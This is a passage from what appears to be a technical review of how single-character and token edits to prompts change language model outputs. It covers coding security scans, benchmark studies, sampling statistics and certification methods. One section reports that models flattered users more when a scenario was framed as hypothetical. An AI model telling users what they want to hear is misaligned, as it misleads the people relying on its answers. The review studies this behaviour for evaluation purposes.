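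The usual solution is to report the effect size alongside the p-value, and to decide beforehand how large an effect has to be to matter. It is best to measure the effect in units that are meaningful for the task, such as the drop in pass rate. A small shift in embedding similarity can hide a large change in meaning, such as a missing "not".

The tester also has to judge each change against the expected behaviour. In another case study, Rauba and colleagues asked language models for advice on a patient's risk of heart disease. Some edits should not affect the advice, such as a different name, while others should, such as a cholesterol level in another risk group. A significant change counted as a false alarm in the first group and as a success in the second. Phi-3-mini was the best model if the tester would accept a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral 7B was the best at 5%.

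A non-significant result does not show that an edit is safe. An edited prompt that passes all ten runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 passes in a row.

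## What scans of language models have found

Sternfeld and colleagues scanned 108 coding prompts with three models, and the running example uses their figure of 18 edits per token. Few other studies come as close to testing every position in a prompt. Most other studies change several words at once or rewrite the whole text.

### A scan of 108 coding prompts

The prompts come from CWEval, a benchmark of small programming tasks in five languages. Code written for each task is prone to a particular security flaw, such as letting a user's input run as a command. For every task, CWEval has one set of tests to check whether the program works and another to check whether it has the flaw. Both are needed because a program that leaves out the requested feature often avoids the flaw too.

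Sternfeld and colleagues applied the 18 edits to every token and ran the models at temperature 0. The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the language and the model's tokenizer, so a complete scan required roughly 215,000 to 258,000 edited prompts per model. Python prompts averaged 100 tokens for Qwen3-Coder, so an average prompt had 1,800 edits, as in the running example.

The table shows how the models did before any edit. The first number in each cell is the percentage of programs that worked, and the second is the percentage that both worked and were secure.

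| Language (tasks) | CodeLlama 70B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (20) | 15.0 / 10.0 | 50.0 / 21.7 | 61.7 / 33.3 |
| C++ (21) | 41.3 / 19.0 | 54.0 / 22.2 | 71.4 / 52.4 |
| Go (19) | 40.4 / 14.0 | 36.8 / 15.8 | 63.2 / 38.6 |
| JavaScript (23) | 49.3 / 26.1 | 65.2 / 39.1 | 60.9 / 43.5 |
| Python (25) | 76.0 / 40.0 | 82.7 / 38.7 | 88.0 / 56.0 |

These low rates limit what the scan can show. CodeLlama wrote working, secure C code for only two of the 20 tasks, so any figure for how often edits broke its secure C code is based on two prompts.

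An edit was more likely to break a program that had passed than to repair one that had failed, especially with CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder was the most accurate of the three models and the least affected by edits. The three types of edit had similar effects, so changing one letter was about as risky as replacing a whole token.

In Python, many tasks had some edits that changed the result, but these were only a small share of each task's edits. In Go, fewer tasks had any such edits, but in those tasks they made up a large share. An average across tasks would hide this difference, which matters to a tester deciding how many edits to run on each prompt.

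### Where the flips are

Within a prompt, the edits that changed the result were concentrated at a few positions. At most of these positions, only a few of the 18 edits changed the result, so the exact change mattered as well as the place. The positions where nearly all 18 changed it tended to be essential parts of the task, such as the values in a worked example.

One task asks for a function that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a subdomain the user types in. Qwen3-Coder's original C program checked every character of the subdomain. At certain positions in the example addresses, at least 70% of the edits led to an insecure or broken program. These programs typically left out the check, which could let an attacker direct the server's requests to another site.

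Edits at sensitive positions can also make the generated code more secure. In a related Python task, Qwen3-Coder's original program was insecure, but most edits to the words "user ID" or to the example value "aBc123" led the model to add a check that the ID contained only letters and digits. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on its training data when an edit damages an essential part of the prompt, but they did not test this explanation.

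When only a few edits to a prompt have an effect, the word they change can look unimportant. One prompt describes a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder, returning True if it succeeds and "otherwise," False. DeepSeek-Coder's original program checked that every file would end up inside that folder, although the prompt did not require this. After an edit changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the new program lacked this check, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. A reviewer would be unlikely to identify "otherwise" as a word that affects security.

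Such a flip is hard to explain afterwards. In another task, the program has to list the contents of "a user-provided directory path". Changing "path" to "LotY" led Qwen3-Coder to replace a safe system call with a command that an attacker could extend. Sternfeld and colleagues say the edit removed the cue that the input was untrusted. But the edited prompt still contains the words "user-provided", and the full phrase "user-provided directory path" appears a few lines later, so it is unclear why the edit changed the program.

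In these models, then, one harmless edit is poor evidence that a position is safe, so testing each position once can miss flips that testing every possible change would find. If two of the 18 edits at a position cause a flip, a tester who tries one at random has an 11% chance of finding a flip. Trying six at random raises the chance to 57%.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, also found that the choice of replacement matters, though they made many edits at once. They replaced about 5% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages, either with random tokens or with tokens chosen to make the text as hard as possible for the model to predict. The positions were the same in both cases. The edit distance between the old and new outputs was about 18% of their length with random tokens and 24 to 26% with chosen tokens. Chosen tokens changed the output more in all six models,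 but the largest had only about 1.5 billion parameters.

Averaged over all the coding prompts, the share of harmful edits rose through the first third of the prompt, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. This pattern may be due to the prompts' similar layout rather than to position itself. The description and examples come before a summary of the inputs and outputs. In the archive task, for instance, the last line repeats the rule about returning True or False, so damage to that line may matter less. Moving the same sentence to different places in a prompt would separate the two explanations, but the scan did not do this. In a prompt organised differently, the middle may not be the most sensitive part.

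### How much of the effect is noise

Sternfeld and colleagues mainly counted a task as affected if at least ten edits changed its result. Ten edits are about 0.4% of the edits to a 130-token prompt, so even a little random variation could make a stable task look affected.

To check for this, they ran every original prompt three times at temperature 0. The results disagreed in only 2 of 324 cases, which they attribute to rounding on the graphics processor. The published pass rates imply slightly more variation. For example, 41.3% of 21 C++ tasks is 8⅔ tasks, and a task can count as a fraction only if its three runs disagreed. Eight of the 15 combinations of model and language contain such fractions. If the pass rates come from the same three runs, at least eight cases must have varied, which is still only 2.5%. The check covered only the original prompts.

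Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment at temperature 0.8. The team sampled ten completions for each original and each edited prompt, compared the pass counts with Fisher's exact test, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all the edits for each combination of model and language. This test is demanding. With about 52,000 edits to CodeLlama's C prompts, and if the baseline is ten runs, even a fall from ten passes to none is significant only when at least 12 edits have results that extreme. The number of tasks with ten or more significant edits was still about the same as the number with ten or more flips at temperature 0, so rounding and sampling cannot explain most of the affected tasks.

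Changes to security alone, where the program still worked but went from secure to insecure or the reverse, were less common than changes to function. Fewer tasks had 50 or more of these security changes (about 2% of the edits to a typical prompt).

The scan did not include leading commercial models because of the cost and because Sternfeld and colleagues wanted to train probes on the models' internal activations, which commercial services do not provide. A scan without probes needs only the outputs, so a tester could run 1,800 edits to one prompt on a commercial model. Until someone does this on many prompts, it is unclear how often current coding assistants would flip. They may flip less often than the three models tested, since the newest of those flipped least, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

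### Studies that change more of the prompt

Most of the broader evidence comes from benchmarks in which researchers alter every question and compare average scores. Romanou and colleagues used 15 kinds of change, including typos, missing words, extra spaces, added personas and paraphrases. Many of these alter several places in a question at once, so the results do not show the effect of a single edit.

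In their summary, they report drops of up to about 12%. The largest average drop in accuracy, 12.8 points, came from adding line breaks, rather than typos, to a prompt that contained solved examples. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small one, and the line breaks were placed around the prompt. With line breaks but no solved examples, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 1.0 point. The team scored the open models by the probabilities of the answer options and the commercial ones by the letter they wrote. Hua and colleagues found that scoring by probabilities can exaggerate the effect of wording, so some of the 12.8 points may come from the scoring method.

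The 63% figure for changed rankings concerns six open models, several of which had nearly equal scores, so small shifts could reorder them. Without solved examples, spaces around punctuation and split words left a rank correlation of about 0.87 to 0.91, while quotation marks and line breaks lowered it to between 0.63 and 0.67. For comparison, swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives 0.94.

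*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with a much wider range of scores. A language model rewrote whole questions, either with synonyms or with a different sentence structure. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the ranking hardly changed, with Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, at least 0.98 for both kinds of rewrite. It was lower, between 0.87 and 0.93, on a reading test and a set of medical cases. Rewording is therefore most likely to affect a choice between models with similar scores.

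Romanou and colleagues calculated the shares of variation due to difficulty and to wording as follows. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the wording. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first term is the variance between questions after averaging over wordings. The second is the variance between wordings of the same question, averaged over questions. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in only two of the four. The questions have averages of 1 and 0.5, so the first term is 0.0625. The variance between wordings is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so the second term is 0.125 and wording accounts for two thirds of the total variance.

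Wording accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but a smaller share on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues think this is because many models have reached similar ability on those two. That is plausible for MMLU, but guessing may be a better explanation for GPQA. When a model can't answer a question, any small change may change which option it picks, even if its answers are stable on questions it can answer.

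The researchers also applied pairs of changes to Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone, and the order in which they applied the changes affected the result. A model that tolerates each of two edits separately may therefore fail when both are present, a failure that a single-edit scan cannot detect.

### How the task changes the effect

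Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) came closer to single edits in *FLUKE*. They had GPT-4o change one linguistic feature of a text at a time and discarded versions that differed too much from the original. Some changes affect one letter or word, while others rewrite a sentence in a casual style or in Singaporean English. People removed invalid versions and decided whether the right answer had changed, so a model that correctly changed its answer after a negation did not count as failing.

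For each kind of change, the study used about 100 pairs of texts per task. It scored a model by the percentage of pairs in which the model was right on one version and wrong on the other:

U = (100/N) Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|,

where N is the number of pairs, and oᵢ and mᵢ are 1 if the model's answers to the original and the modified text are right and 0 if they are wrong. (For the task of finding names, they can also be fractions.) A lower score is better, though getting a question right only after the edit counts against the model too. Random variation also raises U, so differences of one or two points mean little.

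The table shows the average U for five kinds of change on four tasks: finding the names of people, places and other entities, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, solving school maths problems, and following instructions such as "use two bullet points". The first two columns include three older, much smaller models.

| Change | Names | Pronouns | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
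| Capital letters | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Punctuation | 7.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

Capital letters matter for names because they help identify a word as a name. Making a sentence passive changes the order of the people in it, which makes it easier to connect a pronoun to the wrong person. Spelling mistakes in maths problems have almost no effect on models, but negation in instructions has a large effect, so testing only one of these would give a misleading picture of how small changes affect models. Warning GPT-5 that someone had altered the text, and how, did not consistently help.

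Kostić and colleagues also found that the effect of an edit depended on the task. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. On the reading test, the drops were 3.4 and 2.7 points. They conclude that models rely more on particular words than on an abstract understanding of grammar.

But their synonyms sometimes made a question harder. In one example, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a well-known theory in psychology, became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong answer "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". Even a student who knew the theory might hesitate. Some of the 7.7-point drop therefore comes from the loss of technical terms rather than an unreasonable sensitivity to wording. In the reading test, the rewriting left the answer unchanged, which may partly explain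 the smaller drop there.

### Whether better prompts are steadier

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for words that make a prompt less sensitive to rewriting. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times, which gave 132,000 prompts including the originals. The rewrites were substantial. Some added unrelated background information, and others made the request deliberately vague. Qwen-plus answered every prompt, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

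Instructions with a higher average score across the 11 versions also had a smaller standard deviation. The fitted line was

mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation,

with an R² of 0.70. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and say that robustness accounts for 70% of the variance in performance.

Much of this relationship may be arithmetic, because a single bad answer both lowers the average and increases the spread, especially when most scores are near the top of the scale. If all 11 versions score 95, the mean is 95 and the standard deviation is zero. If one of them scores 40 instead, the mean falls to 90 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. The correlation therefore does not show that making a prompt steadier would improve its answers.

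Prompts with consistently high scores more often contained technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". Using such words may help, but the pattern could also reflect the subject, since a prompt that contains "algorithm" is probably about programming, which Qwen-plus may do well. More direct evidence comes from a program that automatically added such words to prompts and reduced the variance of scores for code generation by 40.7%. But the added directions also made the requests more specific, so this does not show that replacing one word with a technical synonym would have the same effect.

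### Rephrased safety evaluations

The wording of a prompt could also affect tests for dishonesty, manipulation or flattery, but the evidence is much weaker. In a five-day project in 2026, a small team rewrote seven prompts from three such tests in 26 ways and ran them on 14 models. They ran each original 20 times and each rewrite four times, and used language models to judge the answers. The results were inconsistent for almost every combination of model, test and type of rewrite, and the team warned that the data were noisy.

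The clearest exception was that presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. More capable models seemed less affected, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. An effect on just one model is weak evidence, since about 18 of the 364 comparisons in each evaluation would look significant by chance.

The coding scan gives better grounds for concern about safety than the project does. The project relied on a model's judgement, whereas the coding scan used fixed security tests and, at temperature 0.8, corrected for the number of edits. But it looked at accidental flaws in code, and its results may not carry over to honesty or flattery.

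### Whether larger models are steadier

In all these studies, the effect of a change depends on the task and, where researchers tested positions separately, on where in the prompt the change is made. The results conflict on whether larger models are less sensitive.

Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on maths problems. The average U was 10.8 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 4.2 for the one with 70 billion and 5.5 for the one with 405 billion. Size helped most with superficial changes. The score for spelling was 10 for the smallest model and 2 for both larger ones, while the score for negation was 22 for the smallest, 17 for the middle one and 18 for the largest.

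Romanou and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size. Without solved examples in the prompt, word-level changes lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 4.3 points and that of the 70-billion-parameter version by 3.4. With solved examples, the larger model lost more, 2.7 points compared with 2.0. Among the Qwen3 models without solved examples, the loss rose slightly with size, from 1.6 points for the smallest to 2.0 for the largest.

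In the coding scan, Sternfeld and colleagues tried the one- and three-character edits on two more models. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss tended to be more sensitive than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The two models come from different companies and differ in much more than size, so this shows only that a large model can be more sensitive than a small one.

Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the loss. However, a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 25.7% of the original questions correctly, about what guessing would give with four options, and lost only 0.9 percentage points. Among more capable models the pattern is less clear. Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 points from a score of 66.0,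 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 9.4 from 85.5, which is a smaller share of its correct answers. On the reading test and the medical cases, larger models tended to lose less.

Reasoning does not always make models much steadier either. In the tests by Otmakhova and colleagues, GPT-5 was the steadiest model on maths and pronouns, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the two reasoning models, were less steady than the other large models at finding names. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces, its average loss of accuracy fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

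The choice of measure can also change how models compare. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens at random, the Qwen2.5 models' ability to predict the text worsened more than the GPT-2 models' did, but the two families' generated outputs changed by almost the same amount.

Some of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing models that start with different abilities. Sternfeld and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting harmful edits only for tasks that the model passed before the edit. But a weak model may pass only the easiest tasks, and its answers to those could be unusually stable. A fairer comparison would apply the same edits only to prompts that both models pass reliably.

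## How many edits must be tested

Most testers can run only part of their edit set, such as 300 of the 1,800 edits in the running example. Whether the results support a claim depends on how the tester picks the 300, and on whether the claim is that flips are rare or that there are none.

### What coverage can mean

Coverage is the share of an edit set about which a test justifies a claim. Testers can count it in several ways:

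- Position coverage is the share of positions in the prompt that received at least one edit.
- Pair coverage is the share of position-and-kind pairs, such as "token 40, one letter changed", that received at least one edit. The running example has three kinds of edit (one character, three characters, whole token) and so 300 pairs.
- Edit coverage is the share of all edits in the set that the tester ran.
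- Weighted coverage is the same share, with each edit counted in proportion to how often it occurs in real use.

Testing each pair once takes 300 tests. This gives 100% position coverage and 100% pair coverage, but only 17% edit coverage.

Edit coverage also depends on which edits the set includes. If each letter of a five-letter token can become any of the 51 other upper- and lower-case letters, there are 5 × 51 = 255 possible one-letter substitutions. The six one-letter changes in the running example are about 2% of these, though they cover the position and the pair completely.

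Weighted coverage can be much higher than edit coverage. If 90 of the 1,800 edits account for 80% of users' typing errors, testing those 90 gives a weighted coverage of 80% and an edit coverage of 5%. Finding the weights is difficult because it requires a record of real typing errors or a good model of them.

### What a random sample supports

Suppose the tester picks 300 of the edits at random and none of them flips the outcome. If a share p of all edits caused flips, the chance that n random tests would miss every one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest flip rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

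(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. With 300 tests and no flips, the flip rate is at most about 1%.

The formula does not depend on the size of the edit set. Testing 300 edits would give the same 1% limit for the 20.1 million token edits of a 100-token prompt, provided the tester drew the 300 at random from the full set. But up to about 200,000 edits, 1% of that set, could still cause a flip.

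When some tests do flip the outcome, the exact binomial interval gives the range of plausible flip rates. For k flips in n tests, the upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer flips would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from i = 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The lower limit is the flip rate at which k or more flips would occur 2.5% of the time. Three flips in 300 tests give an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give −0.1% to 2.1%, which includes impossible negative rates and puts the upper limit too low.

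These formulas treat the edit set as endless. In a set of 1,800, every tested edit is one fewer that could still hold a surprise. If K of N edits cause flips, the chance that n different random tests miss them all is

C(N − K, n) / C(N, n).

For 300 tests out of 1,800, this chance is 5.3% with 16 flips in the set and 4.4% with 17, so the tester can claim that at most 16 edits cause flips. The simpler formula gives 17. With three flips in the sample, the same correction gives a range of 5 to 49 flips in the whole set. The correction matters more as the sample grows. If 900 tests produced no flips, the tester could claim that at most four of the 1,800 edits cause one.

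All of this assumes that a single run shows whether an edit causes a flip. At a temperature above zero, if 300 random edits each pass once, we can conclude only that an edited prompt chosen at random fails at most about 1% of the time. Some individual edits could still fail often.

### Rare flips and single flips

A tester may want to find a flip if there is one, instead of estimating how many there are. The number of random tests this takes rises steeply as flips become rarer:

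| Flips among the 1,800 edits | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 180 | 29 |
| 18 | 275 |
| 5 | 811 |
| 2 | 1,398 |
| 1 | 1,710 |

The tester's 300 runs would probably be enough if there were 18 flips. If there were only one, every edit would be equally likely to be it, so a 95% chance of finding it would require testing 95% of the edits, or about 19.1 million of the 20.1 million token edits.

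Relatively few tests are therefore enough to support a claim about the average, but a claim about the worst case requires testing nearly every edit. To be certain that no edit causes a flip, the tester must test them all or prove mathematically that none can.

The claim needed depends on who chooses the edits. Ordinary users make mistakes without looking for harmful ones, so they will cause few failures if the flip rate is low when weighted by how often each mistake occurs. An attacker who can try many versions of a prompt needs only one that works. A flip rate of 0.06% (one edit in 1,800) may therefore be acceptable for ordinary users but offer no reassurance about attackers.

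A claim about many prompts also depends on how many of them the tester samples. Flips may be concentrated in a few prompts, much as they were in the coding scan's Go tasks. If 5% of prompts are fragile, a random sample of 20 includes none of them 36% of the time, however many edits the tester runs on each prompt. In that case, with a fixed budget, it is better to run a few edits on each of many prompts than to scan a few prompts completely.

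### Spreading the tests over positions

Random sampling ignores where the edits are, which wastes tests when flips are clustered. Suppose again that 18 of the 1,800 edits cause flips, and that these are all 18 possible edits to one token. Testing one edit at each of the 100 positions is certain to find a flip. Testing 100 edits picked at random from the whole set has about a 64% chance of finding one, because some tokens get several tests and others get none.

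The advantage shrinks quickly as the flips spread out. If kᵢ of the 18 edits at position i cause flips, one random test at each position misses them all with a probability equal to the product of (1 − kᵢ/18) over the 100 positions:

| Where the 18 flips are | One test per position | 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 100% | 64% |
| Nine on each of two tokens | 75% | 64% |
| Two on each of nine tokens | 65% | 64% |
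| One on each of 18 tokens | 64% | 64% |

For most of the sensitive positions in the coding scan, only a few of the 18 edits had an effect, so real prompts may be closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. The gain from spreading tests evenly would then be small, but doing so takes no extra effort and at worst performs about as well as random testing.

Dividing a set into groups and drawing a random sample from each is called stratified sampling. It also gives better estimates of the flip rate. The tester calculates the rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of the edit set:

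estimated flip rate = Σ W_h (f_h / n_h),

where group h makes up a share W_h of the set and had f_h flips in n_h tests. With three tests at each of the 100 positions and all 18 flips on one token, the tester always sees exactly three flips in 300 tests, and the estimate is exactly 1%. With 300 tests drawn at random from the whole set, the number of flips would usually be anywhere from none to six.

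The tester has to choose edits at random within each group. Testing only the first edit on the list at each position would give no information about the other 17. The tester should also run at least two edits per group where possible, because the variation within a group can't be estimated from a single test.

Stratified sampling matters most when a small group is important. Deletions are such a group because people often leave out words, but they make up only 100 of the 20.1 million token edits, and 300 random tests have about a one in 670 chance of including any of them. A sensible tester would run all 100 deletions and divide the other 200 tests between substitutions and insertions. The tester would also report the deletion results separately, because even 100 flips among them would hardly change the overall rate.

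### Estimating what is still unseen

The tester can't learn from a flip rate whether the untested edits would cause new kinds of failure. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. Lee and Böhme (2024) describe the problem in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* using an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws balls at random, putting each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will have a colour not yet drawn.

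The Good–Turing estimator, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a remarkably simple answer:

U = f₁/n,

where n is the number of draws and f₁ the number of colours seen exactly once. To see why, take any ball from the sample and imagine that it had been the last one drawn. Its colour would have been new at that point only if no other ball in the sample shared it. The share of such balls in the sample therefore estimates how often a draw brings something new.

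Strictly, this argument applies to a sample with one fewer ball, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. According to Lee and Böhme, the bias is at most 2/(n + 1), which is less than 0.7 percentage points for 300 draws. They also used a search algorithm to find more accurate formulas, whose mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's when there were at least as many draws as colours, so it is hard to improve much on the simple version.

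In a scan, the "colours" can be kinds of outcome. Suppose 300 random edits produce 280 working programs and 20 failures. Twelve of the failing programs leave out a check on the input, five return the wrong type of value, and the other three each fail in a way seen only once. The flip rate is about 6.7%, and the chance that the next random edit causes a new kind of failure is about 3/300, or 1%. If each edit were treated as its own kind, every kind in the sample would be seen only once, and the estimate would be 100%, which is useless.

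In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests software by generating huge numbers of inputs. He ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing program and treated each path that an input took through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of which had been taken by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million.

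Böhme also estimated the total number of paths. With S paths found, f₁ seen once and f₂ seen twice, the formula for a large number of tests is

estimated total = S + f₁²/(2f₂).

AFL had taken 70 paths twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370 paths. By that estimate, it had found 78% of them, counting each path equally. Weighting the paths by how often the fuzzer takes them puts coverage in the same test above 99.999%.

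The estimate of the total was not very reliable. The 12-hour estimate was probably much too high. By 24 hours it had dropped to about 5,200, which was certainly too low, because AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week.

When no test has failed, the estimator can also put an approximate upper limit on the risk of a first failure. A failure would be a new kind of outcome, so it cannot be more likely than new outcomes in general, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. The tester must record more than pass or fail for this to work. If 300 edited prompts all pass and the tester records nothing else, no outcome has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero, though a flip rate of 1% is still plausible. If the tester groups the working programs by method and finds two methods used only once, the estimate is 2/300, or 0.7%. This is lower than the 1% from the 3/n rule, but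 it is a best guess, while the 3/n rule gives an upper limit with a stated confidence.

One edit can also cause several new failures, which inflates the count. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program in which the hundredth test enters a long, unexplored stretch of code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good–Turing divides this by the 100 tests and gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen once, which gives three tests and an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of Good–Turing's. Similarly, a tester scanning a prompt should count an edit only once, even if it breaks a program in five new ways.

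### Searching for failures

A tester who mainly wants to find failures can use early results to choose what to test next, which is called guided search. In a single-edit scan, the tester might try one edit at every position, then more edits at the positions where the first one caused a flip.

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate search on language models that drive a simulated car. The prompt describes the car and its five nearest neighbours, and the model chooses to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The search can set the style to cautious or aggressive, remove any of four types of sensor reading, remove the solved examples, add noise to the readings or shuffle their order. At least one type of reading must remain, which leaves 240 possible combinations. A combination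 can include up to seven changes, but the same kind of search would work on a set of single edits.

The search builds a tree of combinations:

1. It adds one change to a combination it has already tried.
2. It runs the model five times with the new prompt and records the chosen actions.
3. It scores how much the five actions disagree, from 0 if they are all the same to higher values as they become more varied. (Another version of the search scores how badly the actions turn out, for example in a crash.)
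4. It rewards the new change by the increase in the score, and spends more of its later runs on branches with high rewards.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared searches of the whole space with searches of about 60 combinations, a quarter of the space. They called a combination unstable if its five runs produced more than two different actions. In the searches that scored the variety of actions, 60% of the combinations were unstable for Llama 3.2 3B in the full search, compared with 61% and 63% in two smaller ones. For Qwen3 8B, 24% were unstable in the full search and 20% in both smaller ones. The researchers conclude that a partial search can replace a full one.

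This is less impressive as a way of finding failures. A search that homes in on unstable combinations should find a higher proportion of them than random choice would. If 24% of the combinations are unstable for Qwen, 60 chosen at random would include about 14. The guided searches found between 10 and 17 on average, depending on the version, so by this measure they did about as well as chance. The count may understate how well they worked, because the search aimed for strong disagreement or bad driving, not for as many unstable combinations as possible.

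Guided search did better in two case studies with the testing framework *STELLAR*, where it found substantially more failing inputs than existing methods. One study covered malicious and safety-critical requests to language models, and the other covered an in-car assistant that recommends places to visit.

A search can find only failures caused by changes the tester has defined. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote their rules for altering the prompt by hand, which they describe as time-consuming. With only a few hundred combinations, it may be simpler to test them all. Running all 240 five times in each of 20 driving situations requires 24,000 outputs, which they estimate could cost a little over $100 with a commercial model.

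### Why search results are not a failure rate

In the running example, all 18 flips are on one token. Suppose a tester runs one edit at each of the 100 positions, finds a flip, and then runs the other 17 edits at that position. The tester has found 18 flips in 117 tests, a rate of 15%, but the true rate is 1%. The better a search is at finding flips, the more this percentage overstates the true rate. The percentage also depends on when the tester stops, because searching the other positions further would lower it.

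A search that finds no flips is also hard to interpret. The 3/n rule applies only when the tester draws edits at random, so it doesn't apply to 300 tests that the search picked. If the search tested the wrong edits, finding no flips is weak evidence that the rest of the set has none.

Software testers have seen the same problem with Good–Turing estimates. The fuzzer AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and generates variations of them, so its chance of finding a particular error can rise during the test. In one run from Böhme's 2018 experiments, the formula predicted from the first ten minutes that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but AFL covered 83.3%. He still found the estimates reasonably accurate overall. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call the problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators designed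 for random testing substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer learns from its results, so a tester who relied on them would stop too early.

The simplest solution is to keep random sampling separate from targeted search. With 300 runs, the tester could use 200 for a random sample, two at each position, and the other 100 to search around any flips or try edits that look dangerous. Only the first 200 count towards the flip rate. If none of them flips the outcome, the rate is at most about 1.5%. The tester should report any flips the search finds alongside the estimated rate.

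## Proving that no edit in a set changes the answer

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no edit in a stated set changes the model's answer. Testing a random sample of edits can show that such changes are rare, but not that there are none. A tester can get a certificate by running the model on every edit in the set, by calculating limits on how much the edits can change the model's internal values, or by replacing the model's single answer with a vote that a few edits cannot overturn.

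### Running every edit

If a tester runs all 1,800 edits and the answer never changes, this proves that none of those edits changes the answer, but it proves nothing about edits outside the list. The proof holds only if the model is deterministic, meaning that the same prompt always gives the same output.

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) exhaustively checked small networks that label film reviews as positive or negative and news articles by topic. Each character had only one possible replacement, taken from a neighbouring key. Counting the original, the largest set for a film review still grew from 206 versions with up to one typo to 21,116 with up to two and 1,436,026 with up to three.

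The exhaustive check found failures that an attack program called HotFlip had missed. One network, trained to resist HotFlip, labelled 74.9% of reviews correctly when HotFlip chose up to three typos, but 25.8% when the researchers tried every combination. HotFlip missed, for example, that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative label into a positive one.

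Newer attacks come much closer, at least for single edits. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, tried every single-character substitution, insertion and deletion on small classifiers, up to 85,686 edits for one news article. In one set of tests, 62.07% of articles kept the right label under every edit, and 62.20% kept it under an attack called Charmer. The exhaustive check was needed to show that Charmer missed a failure in only about one article in 800.

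### Calculating limits inside the model

Bound propagation avoids running the model separately on every edit. The tester encloses all the edited inputs in one region, calculates a region that contains every output they could produce at each layer, and checks whether the original answer must still score highest. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the region is a range for each number in the layer.

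Suppose the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and every edit keeps x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The network computes a = 2x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5.

1. In the linear layer, a is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 4. In the same way, b lies between −0.5 and 1.5.
2. The next step, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The range for a is still 1 to 4, and the range for b becomes 0 to 1.5.
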